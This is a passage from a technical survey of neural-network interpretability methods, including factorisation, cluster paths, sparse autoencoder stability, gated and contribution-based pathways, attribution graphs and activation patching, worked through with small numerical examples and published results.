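|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Part 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The score on part 1 is 1 for negated sentences and 0 for the rest, and the score on part 2 is 1 for questions and 0 for the rest. Apart from changes to the order and scale of the parts, no other exact solution exists. For instance, subtracting some of part 2 from part 1 would give C a negative loading. The solution is unique only because A and C each respond to a single feature. If every unit responded to both, other solutions would fit equally well.

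Many activations are negative, which rules out ordinary NMF. Semi-NMF allows negative loadings but still requires non-negative scores. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies semi-NMF to the neurons in a feed-forward layer. Each feature is a pattern of neurons that are active together. Multiplying this pattern by the layer's output weights shows what the feature adds to the residual stream.

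The looser rule allows more solutions. In the six-unit network, part 1 could have loadings of 1, 1, −0.5, 0, 1.5 and 0 while part 2 stayed the same, and the fit would still be exact. But the score on part 2 would be 1 for a question plus 0.5 for a negation, so its correlation with the question attribute would fall from 1 to 0.89, and its correlation with negation would rise from 0 to 0.45. Choosing between the solutions requires a further criterion, such as a preference for sparse scores.

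### Paths as groups of inputs

*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) groups the rows of the activation matrix instead of the columns. At each chosen layer, it runs k-means, which places K centres among the inputs and assigns each input to the nearest one. An input's path is its sequence of cluster numbers, such as 2→5→1.

A cluster path is a group of inputs, not of units. It has no loadings, so to find which units it involves, an analyst would have to compare the units' activations on inputs inside and outside the cluster.

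Redundant units can affect the clusters. In the first layer of the six-unit network, two clusters separate negated sentences from the rest, because A and B both respond to negation while only C responds to questions. The squared distances within the clusters add up to 1 for this split and 2 for a split by question. Without B, the two splits would tie, so B determines which attribute separates the clusters even though it has no effect on the output.

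Kroeger and Bindschaedler propose four measures:

| Measure | How it works |
|---|---|
| Path complexity | Multiply the numbers of clusters in all the chosen layers |
| Weighted purity | Find the share of inputs that belong to the most common class on their path |
| Decision-alignment faithfulness | Train a random forest (a set of decision trees) on the paths and see how well it predicts the network's answers |
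| Path agreement | Alter each input and find the share of layers in which it stays in the same cluster |

Faithfulness in this sense is about prediction. It does not require the clusters to play any part in producing the answer.

To test whether the paths reveal what a network has learned, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a small image classifier to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With a probability of 90%, they added a red patch to each cat and a blue patch to each dog. The network reached 96.5% accuracy on test images with the same rule, but only 54% when the patch colours were random. They clustered 10,000 images at four layers, using 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters, which allows 24 paths. Three of them covered all but three images:

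| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, a few others |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed |

The paths follow colour slightly more closely than species. On the first path, 99.96% of the patches are blue and 98.9% of the animals are dogs. Weighted purity is 0.96 on normal test images and 0.54 on images with random colours, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

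The drop in accuracy already shows that the network relies on the patches, so the paths only confirm this. They would be useful if nobody knew about the cue, but someone would then have to notice it by looking at the images on each path. The sequence of clusters also adds little here, because the last cluster number alone identifies all three paths. In the first three layers, images with mixed colours share clusters with the red ones. They could not have formed a third group because each of these layers has only two clusters.

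Earlier layers contributed more in a classifier of hair colour in celebrity photographs. With five clusters in the final layer, faithfulness was 71% for that layer alone and 81% for the full path. Using fifteen final-layer clusters raised faithfulness to about 90% but tripled the number of possible paths. The paths were less stable than the predictions. Shifting the images by up to 5% of their width and height reduced path agreement to 81% and accuracy to 91%, with both scores set to 100% for the unshifted images.

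Kroeger and Bindschaedler also clustered four layers of a large vision transformer. Of 800,000 possible paths, 28,712 occurred, and the 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images. They interpret the small share of paths used as a sign that the network concentrates on a few of them. The number of images also limits this share, since 50,000 images could follow at most 50,000 paths, or 6% of the total.

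### Learned features as units

A sparse autoencoder replaces the original units with new ones before the analyst builds any pathway. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list, called a dictionary. For an activation vector *h*, it computes

*z* = ReLU(W₁*h* + *b*₁) and *ĥ* = W₂*z* + *b*₂,

where *z* holds the features' activations and *ĥ* is the reconstruction of *h*. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds. Training minimises

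‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α Σ *z*ᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and α sets the balance between them. TopK, a popular variant, drops the activity penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations. As in semi-NMF, scores can't be negative but directions can have any sign. However, the autoencoder usually has many more features than there are units, and it assumes only a few are active at once.

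The features then become the columns of a new activation matrix. An analyst can group the features by correlation, trace their effects for a single prompt, or switch them off together. An autoencoder trained on one layer gives features for that layer only, so a pathway across layers still needs a rule for linking features from different layers.

A matrix with sparse columns also needs many rows. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on GPT-2. The features that appeared most reliably were active on an average of 0.44% of tokens. Such a feature would be active in about two rows of a 400-row matrix, too few for a useful correlation. Some features never activate. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that in feed-forward layers, fewer than half the features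 in a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons might be active enough to interpret.

### Dictionary size

The number of features in an autoencoder affects what each one represents. For the earlier pair of units, with activations *n* + *q* and *n* − *q*, an autoencoder with two features can learn one direction for negations, (1, 1), and one for questions, (1, −1), each scaled to length 1. On a negated question, the units have the values 2 and 0 and both features are active at 1.41, so the total penalty is 2.83α.

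With a third feature, the autoencoder can give negated questions their own direction, (1, 0), which reduces the penalty on them to 2α. The negation feature then no longer activates on negated questions, so its correlation with negation across the four sentences drops from 1 to 0.58, even though the network being studied has not changed.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the same tendency in published work, called feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary may replace one feature with several more specific ones. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature such as "starts with L" can fail to activate on "lion" because a specific feature for that word activates instead. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Leask and others showing that features change with dictionary size and can be merged across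 dictionaries. An analyst who finds no single feature for an attribute may therefore need to add several features together or train a smaller dictionary.

### Agreement between random seeds

The random seed sets an autoencoder's initial weights. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported, based on two seeds, that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose tested whether individual features recur across seeds by training two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order.

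Since features have no fixed order, they were matched with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. The algorithm was run once on the weights that read each feature and once on those that write it. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of features appeared in just one autoencoder. For Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features trained from two different seeds shared 30% of them.

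Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the agreement, and longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies with over 90% agreement used smaller dictionaries and a ReLU design with the activity penalty. They also found this design to be more consistent than TopK. Some features without a partner were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

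Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 and looked for each feature of one autoencoder in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This is much higher than 42%, but the model, the part of the network and the dictionary size all differed, and so did the rule, which compared only the writing directions. They called a feature stable if it appeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%:

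| Type of autoencoder | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU design was the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. JumpReLU explained as much variance as the largest TopK setting and had a third as many unstable features. More training did not eliminate the unstable features in TopK, and their share levelled off at about 8%.

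Unstable features contributed less to GPT-2's predictions than stable ones. Removing them from the reconstruction did little harm, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features are rarely active. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words.

But the unstable features together occupied similar regions of the activation space in different runs, even though their individual directions changed, so they were not just noise. Similarly, when eigenvalues are equal in PCA, the subspace their components span is determined but the individual directions are not. In a simulation with 100 known features, the 20 confined to a single plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. An analyst who can't reproduce a feature may therefore still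 be able to reproduce the group it belongs to.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, but automatically written feature descriptions could still score highly. A high-scoring description is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a reliable unit for building pathways.

Even if only a modest share of features are unreliable, a pathway built from many features is likely to include some of them. If an analyst picked ten features at random from the TopK autoencoder with 64 active features, the chance that all ten were stable would be 0.522¹⁰, or about 0.15%. Choosing features that strongly affect predictions should improve the odds, since those are more often stable. Gerasimov and colleagues improved the odds further by pooling features from several runs, keeping the ones that reappeared most often and training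 briefly again. The resulting dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

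## Pathways traced for a single input

Some methods start from a single input and keep the units that the network's output depends on. Factoring and clustering can't explain why a network gave one particular answer, because they group units by their behaviour over a whole sample. With single-input methods, each input has its own pathway, so an analyst who wants to know which pathway tracks an attribute usually has to combine the pathways from many inputs.

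### A gate for every channel

Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, look for a small part of an image classifier that gives the same answer as the whole. They work mainly with VGG-16, a convolutional network with about 4,000 channels. A channel is the grid of activations that one filter produces as it slides across the image. They give each channel *k* a gate, λₖ, that multiplies all its activations. A gate of 0 removes the channel, and a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged.

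For one image *x*, the method looks for gates that minimise

L(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*; λ)) + γ Σ λₖ, with every λₖ ≥ 0.

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of class probabilities from the whole network, and *f*(*x*; λ) is the list from the network with gates. L is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two lists agree. The second term penalises open gates, and Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.05. The objective does not use the correct label, so the gates preserve the network's prediction even when it is wrong.

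All gates start at 1. The method adjusts them in 30 steps and keeps the best set that still gives the original answer. Gates can rise as high as 10, which lets the remaining channels make up for the missing ones. In the six-unit network, the output for the plain question is λ_C × λ_E, so keeping those two gates near 1 and closing the rest preserves it with the fewest open gates. The resulting pathway is C and E, as before.

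On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the paths contained 13.5% of the channels on average. Two simpler methods removed the weights or channels with the smallest values, 2% at a time, until the network's answer changed. About 89% remained. The gates had an advantage in this comparison because they could amplify what they kept, while the simpler methods couldn't.

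Wang and colleagues also switched off path channels across the whole network. Switching off the 1% with the largest gates, about five channels per image, lowered accuracy by 34%, and switching off the entire path lowered it almost to zero. They do not report the effect of switching off the same number of channels with large activations, which might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

The gates for many images form a table like an activation matrix, with one row per image. When Wang and colleagues clustered the rows, gates in later layers matched the image classes better than gates in earlier ones. Within the class "tench", a freshwater fish, one cluster contained images of the fish lying horizontally and another contained images of anglers holding it. The gates can therefore reflect attributes that the class labels leave out.

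### The right output from the wrong units

Khakzar and colleagues object that a subnetwork can reproduce an output without containing the units that produced it. They focus on dead neurons, which have zero activation on the given input. Removing an active neuron changes what the next layer receives, which can activate a dead neuron.

Suppose unit G detects figs and unit H detects a bright background. On a photograph of figs, G is 2 and H is 1. In the next layer, U is half of G, and V is H minus G, with negative values set to zero. The output, a score for "fig", is U plus V.

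| | G | H | U | V | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only G and U kept | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only H and V kept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both pairs reproduce the output exactly, so a rule that requires only a small number of units and the same output can't distinguish between them. But V was dead in the whole network, and H had no effect on the output. An analyst who found the second pair would link the answer "fig" to bright backgrounds.

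The starting values of the gates can determine which pair the method finds. With every gate at 1, V stays at zero, and small changes to the gates of H and V don't affect the output. Only the penalty acts on those two gates, so it closes them and leaves G and U open. If the gates instead start at 0.2 for G, 0.9 for H, 0.3 for U and 0.8 for V, then V receives 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and becomes active. The output is 0.46, and lowering the gate of G raises it towards 1 fastest, because G suppresses V. The method ends up with H and V.

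Wang and colleagues started all gates at 1 without discussing the choice. Khakzar and colleagues compared this with random starting values on 1,000 ImageNet images in VGG-16, using 90% sparsity, so each pathway kept 10% of the neurons. With gates starting at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons had originally been dead. Random starting values produced pathways further from the initially active neurons. Starting at 1 had therefore hidden most of the problem, because the search began at the original activity pattern and stayed close to it.

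In a third method, greedy pruning, about 69% of the selected neurons were dead. Khakzar and colleagues designed it to keep dead neurons by repeatedly removing only the active neuron with the least effect. The result shows that the objective allows a selection made up mostly of dead neurons, not that pruning usually produces one.

Khakzar and colleagues also examined pathways at 98% sparsity. They restricted the network to the pathway for one photograph, then adjusted a new image to maximise the score. For a photograph of figs, pathways chosen by contribution gave recognisable figs. Pathways chosen by pruning gave images that looked like noise, except when the gates had started at 1. They present this result as pictures and do not measure how often it holds.

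### Choosing units by contribution

Their alternative is to rank neurons by how much they contribute to the output, Φ. The simplest contribution is the change in Φ when neuron *j* goes to zero, which they approximate as

*c*ⱼ = | *a*ⱼ × ∂Φ/∂*a*ⱼ |,

where *a*ⱼ is the neuron's activation and ∂Φ/∂*a*ⱼ is the rate at which the output changes with it. In the fig network, G has a contribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and U also has 1, while H and V have 0. The method therefore selects G and U. A dead neuron always has a contribution of zero, so finding no dead neurons in these pathways is a consequence of the formula and not separate evidence for it.

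The approximation works better here than the exact contribution of G, which it approximates. If the analyst sets G to zero and reruns the network, V produces the output instead, and it stays at 1. The exact contribution of G is therefore zero, although G produced the original output.

A second version, integrated gradients, raises the activations gradually from zero to their actual values and averages the rate of change along the way:

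*c*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂Φ(α*a*)/∂*a*ⱼ dα.

Khakzar and colleagues use 50 steps. The contributions in any one layer add up to the drop in output when that whole layer is set to zero, so neurons from different layers can be ranked in a single list.

Both versions treat zero as the absence of a feature, so they can miss units that matter by being inactive. When the input is the plain statement, every unit in the six-unit network is zero, so every contribution is zero and the pathway is empty. If the average activations are used as the baseline instead, A lowers the output by 1 and C lowers it by 0.5, which explains why the output is 0 rather than its average of 1.5. An analyst studying sentences without a negation would need a baseline of this kind.

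Khakzar and colleagues tested their pathways by using them to rank the pixels of each image. They removed the highest-ranked pixels, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy as they removed more. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the summary score (lower is better) was 0.574 for neuron contributions and 0.741 for the same formula applied directly to pixels. On a set of bird photographs, the scores were 0.099 and 0.242. These results support measuring contributions at the neurons. But the test did not include pixel rankings from pruned pathways, so it can't show that contributions select better pathways than pruning does.

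### Why the selected pathway is locally linear

The pixel rankings depend on a property of ReLU networks. A neuron is active if its weighted sum, *z*, is positive. As long as no neuron switches between active and inactive, the output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

The input can move in any direction by at least

|*z*ⱼ| / ‖∇*z*ⱼ‖

before neuron *j* switches, where ∇*z*ⱼ lists how quickly *z*ⱼ changes with each pixel. A neuron with *z* = 0.6 and a gradient of length 2 allows a distance of 0.3. One with *z* = 0.1 and a gradient of length 4 allows only 0.025. The smallest of these distances is the radius of a ball around the input in which the network is linear.

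Khakzar and colleagues isolate a pathway by fixing every neuron outside it at its original value. A fixed neuron can't switch, so only the neurons in the pathway limit the radius. Each of them has a positive contribution, which requires a positive activation and therefore a positive *z*. Every distance is then positive, including the smallest, which is the radius. If the second neuron in the example were outside the pathway and nothing else changed, the radius would grow from 0.025 to 0.3.

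Inside the ball, each pixel has a constant effect on the output of this simplified network, and that effect determines the pixel's rank. The proof shows that the ball exists, but not that it is large enough to be useful. Local linearity also doesn't clearly distinguish contribution-based pathways from pruned ones. A dead neuron with *z* = −0.5 stays inactive under small enough changes to the input, so a pathway that includes it can be locally linear too.

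### Predicted, pixel and concept pathways

Learning gates separately for every image is slow, and two images of the same class can end up with very different pathways. Lin, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, instead train a second model to predict the pathway from the classifier's activations. The training rewards pathways that reproduce the original prediction and penalises large ones, so the number of neurons can vary from image to image. Their pathways for images of the same class also overlap much more, as these scores for two classifiers on ImageNet show:

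| Method | AlexNet | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted pathways | 60.0% | 58.0% |
| Learned gates, starting at 1 | 19.4% | 27.4% |
| Contributions (integrated gradients) | 18.7% | 17.5% |

The higher overlap may come partly from the second model, which is designed to use class information from late layers when it selects neurons in early ones. It could therefore give images of the same class similar early pathways even if the classifier processes them differently, which would inflate any correlation between pathway and class.

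The published figures also call for caution. Lin and colleagues report an overlap of 0.00% between random selections, although two random sets that each contain 5% of the neurons should overlap by about 2.6%. They also report 99.9% accuracy for both unmodified classifiers on shrunken ImageNet images, whereas the larger VGG-16 reached 70.8% on ImageNet in the study by Wang and colleagues.

*Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (Lyu, Pang and Wang, 2024) also accounts for location by tracing each pixel forward through the filters, without further training. The activations on the image determine which routes a pixel can take. For each channel in 18 layers, the method records the share of the image whose strongest pathways pass through it. This gives 5,696 numbers per image, and their averages differed significantly between classes in a sample of 60 images.

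The method adds 1 to every filter weight, so the strength of a pixel pathway differs from the strength of the signal in the network. Weights of −0.5 and 0.5 become 0.5 and 1.5, which means a connection that suppresses a channel counts as a pathway into it.

The definitions can also lead to different conclusions about adversarial images, which contain small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues found that in later layers, the gates for such images resembled those for the wrong class. Lyu and colleagues found that the altered images were further from images of the wrong class than the unaltered ones were. But they compared all layers together, so differences in early layers may have outweighed a resemblance in later ones.

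In *ConceptFlow*, pathways connect concepts such as "vertical stroke", "cornered shape" and "digit 7". Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) estimate how strongly each filter in an image classifier relates to each concept, then calculate rank correlations between the concepts of filters in neighbouring layers. A correlation above a threshold counts as a pathway. The calculation needs many images, so the result describes a sample rather than a single input. The correlations also measure dependence, not the passing of signals.

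Mu and colleagues tested the pathways by setting the connections between linked filters to zero. In a network that separates even from odd digits, accuracy fell from 99.6% to about 50%, the level of guessing, after they removed nearly 30% of all connections this way. When they removed connections outside the pathways instead, accuracy was still around 60% with nearly 95% gone. This is good evidence that the selected connections matter for the task, although it doesn't confirm that the concepts attached to them are right.

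A second network separated carnivores from herbivores with 83.9% accuracy. Removing concept pathways reduced this to as little as 40%, while other kinds of pruning reduced it to about 60%. Mu and colleagues interpret the 40% result, which is worse than guessing, as a sign that the network had lost its semantic structure, but a network that always gave the rarer answer would also score 40%, because the two classes make up 60% and 40% of the images.

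### Attribution graphs in language models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, introduced attribution graphs, which trace one prompt through a language model. The units are learned features instead of neurons, because neurons are often polysemantic. The method builds a replacement model by swapping the feed-forward blocks for transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing its own input. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones.

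These predictions are imperfect, so the method adds an error node for each block and token to supply the missing part of the block's output. It also fixes the attention patterns (how much each token draws on the others) and certain scaling factors at the values they had in the original model on the prompt. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

Holding those values constant also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The weight of the edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is

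edge(*s*, *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ,

where *a*ₛ is the activation of the source and *w*ₛₜ is the effect of one unit of that activation on the target's input, added up over all direct routes. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the nonlinearity, apart from a constant.

The full graph is usually too large to read, so the analyst prunes it. One way is to divide the absolute value of each edge by the total for all edges into the same target. If A is the matrix of these shares, a node's influence through routes of every length is its entry in

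A + A² + A³ + …

Suppose the score for the next word "are" receives 3 from a "plural verb" feature and 1 from an error node. The "plural verb" feature in turn receives 2 from "plural subject", 0.5 from "present tense" and −0.5 from a second error node. The influences on "are" are:

| Node | Influence |
|---|---|
| Plural verb | 0.75 |
| Plural subject | 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.50 |
| First error node | 0.25 |
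| Present tense | 0.75 × 1/6 = 0.125 |
| Second error node | 0.75 × 1/6 = 0.125 |

If the analyst keeps the strongest nodes until they hold 80% of the total, the first three remain. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any route that reaches one ends there unexplained. If "plural subject" and "present tense" are the other starting points in this graph, error nodes account for 37.5% of the influence, and that share of the answer is unexplained.

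The graph also can't show why an attention head attended to one token and not another, because the method holds the attention patterns constant. The error nodes force the outputs to match the original model's, so the match is not evidence that the original model uses the same features. To test whether it does, the analyst has to change the original model's activations along the features' directions and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

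### From single inputs to a class or attribute

To find a pathway for negation, the analyst traces many negated sentences and combines the results. If the traces are attribution graphs, which list a feature separately at each token, the analyst first has to merge each feature's entries across tokens. Three rules for combining the pathways are common. Intersection keeps the units that appear in every pathway, frequency keeps those that appear in more than a chosen share of the pathways, and averaging keeps those with the highest average contribution.

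Take ten negated sentences and four units with these contributions. A unit belongs to a sentence's pathway if its contribution is at least 1.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 4.0 |
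| S | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Intersection keeps only P. A 70% frequency threshold keeps P and Q. Averaging selects R and Q if the analyst keeps two units.

Intersection becomes stricter as the sample grows. If a unit has an independent 95% chance of appearing in each pathway, it has a 60% chance of remaining after ten inputs but only a 0.6% chance after a hundred. A frequency threshold avoids this. Lin and colleagues used a 70% threshold in an experiment with AlexNet, and the class pathways worked about as well when they came from fewer images. That would also happen if their second model gave nearly every image of a class the same pathway.

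Averaging lets a few inputs dominate, as happens with R here. Dividing each sentence's contributions by their total before averaging reduces R's average from 4.0 to 0.19, well below Q's 0.50 and just above P's 0.18.

In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) score each filter for a given class by multiplying its average activation by an index of how strongly it can affect the class score. They then keep the top 10% of filters in each of the last six convolutional layers of VGG-16. This product of averages can differ from the filter's average contribution. For example, a filter with activations of 2 and 0 on two images, and effects of 0 and 3, contributes nothing on either image, but the product of its averages is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5.

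Without further training, the reduced networks accepted 98.6% of the images from their own class and 11.0% of the others. Yu and colleagues consider this satisfactory. But if ten classes were equally common, a reduced network shown a thousand images would correctly accept about 99 and wrongly accept another 99, so about half the accepted images would belong to other classes. The selected filters preserve most of what the network needs to recognise a class, but less of what it needs to reject images from other classes.

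None of the three rules uses inputs without the attribute. Suppose the analyst also traces ten sentences with no negation. P contributes 1 to all of them, Q contributes 3 to one, R contributes 20 to two others, and S contributes to none. If a pathway's score is the sum of its units' contributions, the correlations with negation over all twenty sentences are:

| Rule | Units | Correlation with negation |
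|---|---|---|
| Intersection | P | Undefined, because P never changes |
| Frequency | P, Q | 0.70 |
| Averaging | Q, R | 0.14 |

The network may use P for every sentence, and R may respond to something unrelated to negation, such as a quotation. S is in the pathways of four negated sentences and no other sentences, so its membership has a correlation of 0.50 with negation. S may detect a particular word, such as "never", but all three rules exclude S. The analyst can find units like S by correlating each unit's membership with the attribute before combining the pathways.

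## Pathways found by intervention

Attribution graphs and contribution scores estimate how much each unit mattered to one output. An analyst can also change an activation and measure how the output changes. Researchers who do this over many inputs usually look for the circuit behind one chosen behaviour, including the connections between its units.

### Swapping one connection at a time

The first step is to write the network as a graph. In a transformer, the nodes are usually the attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Later nodes read what earlier ones add to the residual stream, so each node has an edge to every later one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks. The number is high partly because each head has three inputs, and an edge into each input counts separately. Two of the inputs determine where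 the head attends, and the third supplies what it copies.

The analyst then chooses a behaviour, a set of inputs that produce it and a metric for how strongly it occurs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) identifies these choices as the common starting point of circuit studies. Each input also needs an altered version without whatever triggers the behaviour. Testing one edge then takes four steps:

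1. Run the network on the normal input and record the metric.
2. Run it on the altered input and save the activations.
3. Run it on the normal input again, but replace the signal along one edge with the signal from the altered run.
4. Record how much the metric changes.

Researchers call this activation patching. If *e* is the edge's normal signal, *e*′ is its altered signal and L is the metric, the effect of the edge on input *x* is

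| L(*x*, with *e* replaced by *e*′) − L(*x*) |.

The analyst averages the effect over many pairs of inputs and keeps the edges with the largest averages.

Suppose the normal input to the six-unit network is the negated question, which gives an output of 3, and the altered input is the plain question. Replacing the signal from A to E with its value on the altered input changes it from 1 to 0, and the output falls to 1. C also contributes to the output, but replacing its signal to E changes nothing because C is 1 on both inputs. If the altered input were the plain statement, replacing C's signal would lower the output to 2. Patching therefore finds the edges that carry the difference between two inputs, so the edges it finds depend on the choice of altered input.

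Testing edges one at a time can miss edges that can substitute for each other. Suppose heads Y and Z each send 1 to the output on the normal input and 0 on the altered one, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Replacing either signal alone with its value from the altered input leaves the output at 1, so both edges appear useless.

ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), proposed in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, deals with this by making its swaps cumulative. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains, it starts at the output and works back towards the input. It swaps each edge in turn and usually measures the effect by the KL divergence from the full network's prediction. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold, the edge stays swapped for the rest of the search. In the example, ACDC would remove whichever edge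 it tested first and keep the other. Reversing the order would give a circuit that shares no edges with the first, and both circuits would reproduce the output exactly.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2 Small

The best-known example is the study of indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). In this task, a sentence names two people and then has one give something to the other, and the model must predict the recipient's name. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". The metric is the difference between the two names' logits, which are the raw scores the model gives possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. A gap of that size makes the correct name about 35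 times as likely as the other, since e^3.56 ≈ 35.

For the altered inputs, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones. The grammar stays the same, but no name appears twice, so nothing indicates which name should come next. They then worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces what a head sends along chosen routes and leaves its other routes alone. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

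| Group | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | Detect that "John" has already appeared |
| Previous token heads | Pass information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Induction heads | Use that information to detect the repeated name |
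| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are switched off |

Wang and colleagues checked these roles separately. For example, they simulated each name mover attending fully to a name, and that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The backup name movers are an example of the problem with Y and Z, because they only take over once the ordinary name movers stop working.

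The circuit leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which the researchers did not analyse in detail. They found that removing any one block after the first had little effect, but removing all of them together destroyed the behaviour. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) deleted 30% of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons and left all 26 of the circuit's heads in place. Accuracy on the task fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, and one name mover now gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. The heads could still copy a name, but they needed information from outside the circuit to choose the right one.

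### Measuring faithfulness

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour when every edge outside it carries the altered signal. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use this common measure:

faithfulness = (M_C(*x*) − M(*x*′)) / (M(*x*) − M(*x*′)),

where M is the full network's metric, M_C is the metric with only the circuit intact, *x* is the normal input and *x*′ is the altered one. If the full network scores 3.5 on the normal input and −0.5 on the altered one, and the circuit scores 2.7, faithfulness is 3.2/4 = 0.8.

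The faithfulness score can be negative or exceed 1. If the full network's metric changes by 0.1 between the two inputs and the circuit's changes by 0.5, the score is 5. Wu and colleagues find that the worst scores on individual inputs tend to occur where the network's own behaviour is weak, and attribute these scores mainly to the formula.

The score also depends on which signals count as part of the circuit. Suppose a circuit contains one edge from a head with 200 outgoing edges. A strict test preserves only that edge, while a looser one preserves all 200. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two tests in five Pythia language models. The looser test raised the accuracy of the same set of edges by 22 to 85 percentage points. The paper reports that most circuit studies use the looser test, so many published circuits may depend on edges that nobody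 selected.

A highly faithful circuit can also be incomplete. In the earlier example, a circuit with Y alone reproduces the output but omits the network's second route through Z. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness (whether the circuit contains every node the network uses for the task) and minimality (whether it contains any irrelevant nodes). Their circuit did better than a simpler faithful one but failed the hardest tests.

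### Estimating every edge at once

Activation patching is slow. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the number of runs grows with the number of inputs times the number of parts tested. Testing 32,491 edges on 1,000 pairs of inputs would take more than 32 million runs.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace the swap with an estimate. They treat the metric as a straight line near the edge's normal signal, which is a first-order Taylor expansion:

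L(*e*′) ≈ L(*e*) + (*e*′ − *e*) · ∂L/∂*e*.

Subtracting L(*e*) from both sides gives the estimated effect of the swap:

L(*e*′) − L(*e*) ≈ (*e*′ − *e*) · ∂L/∂*e*.

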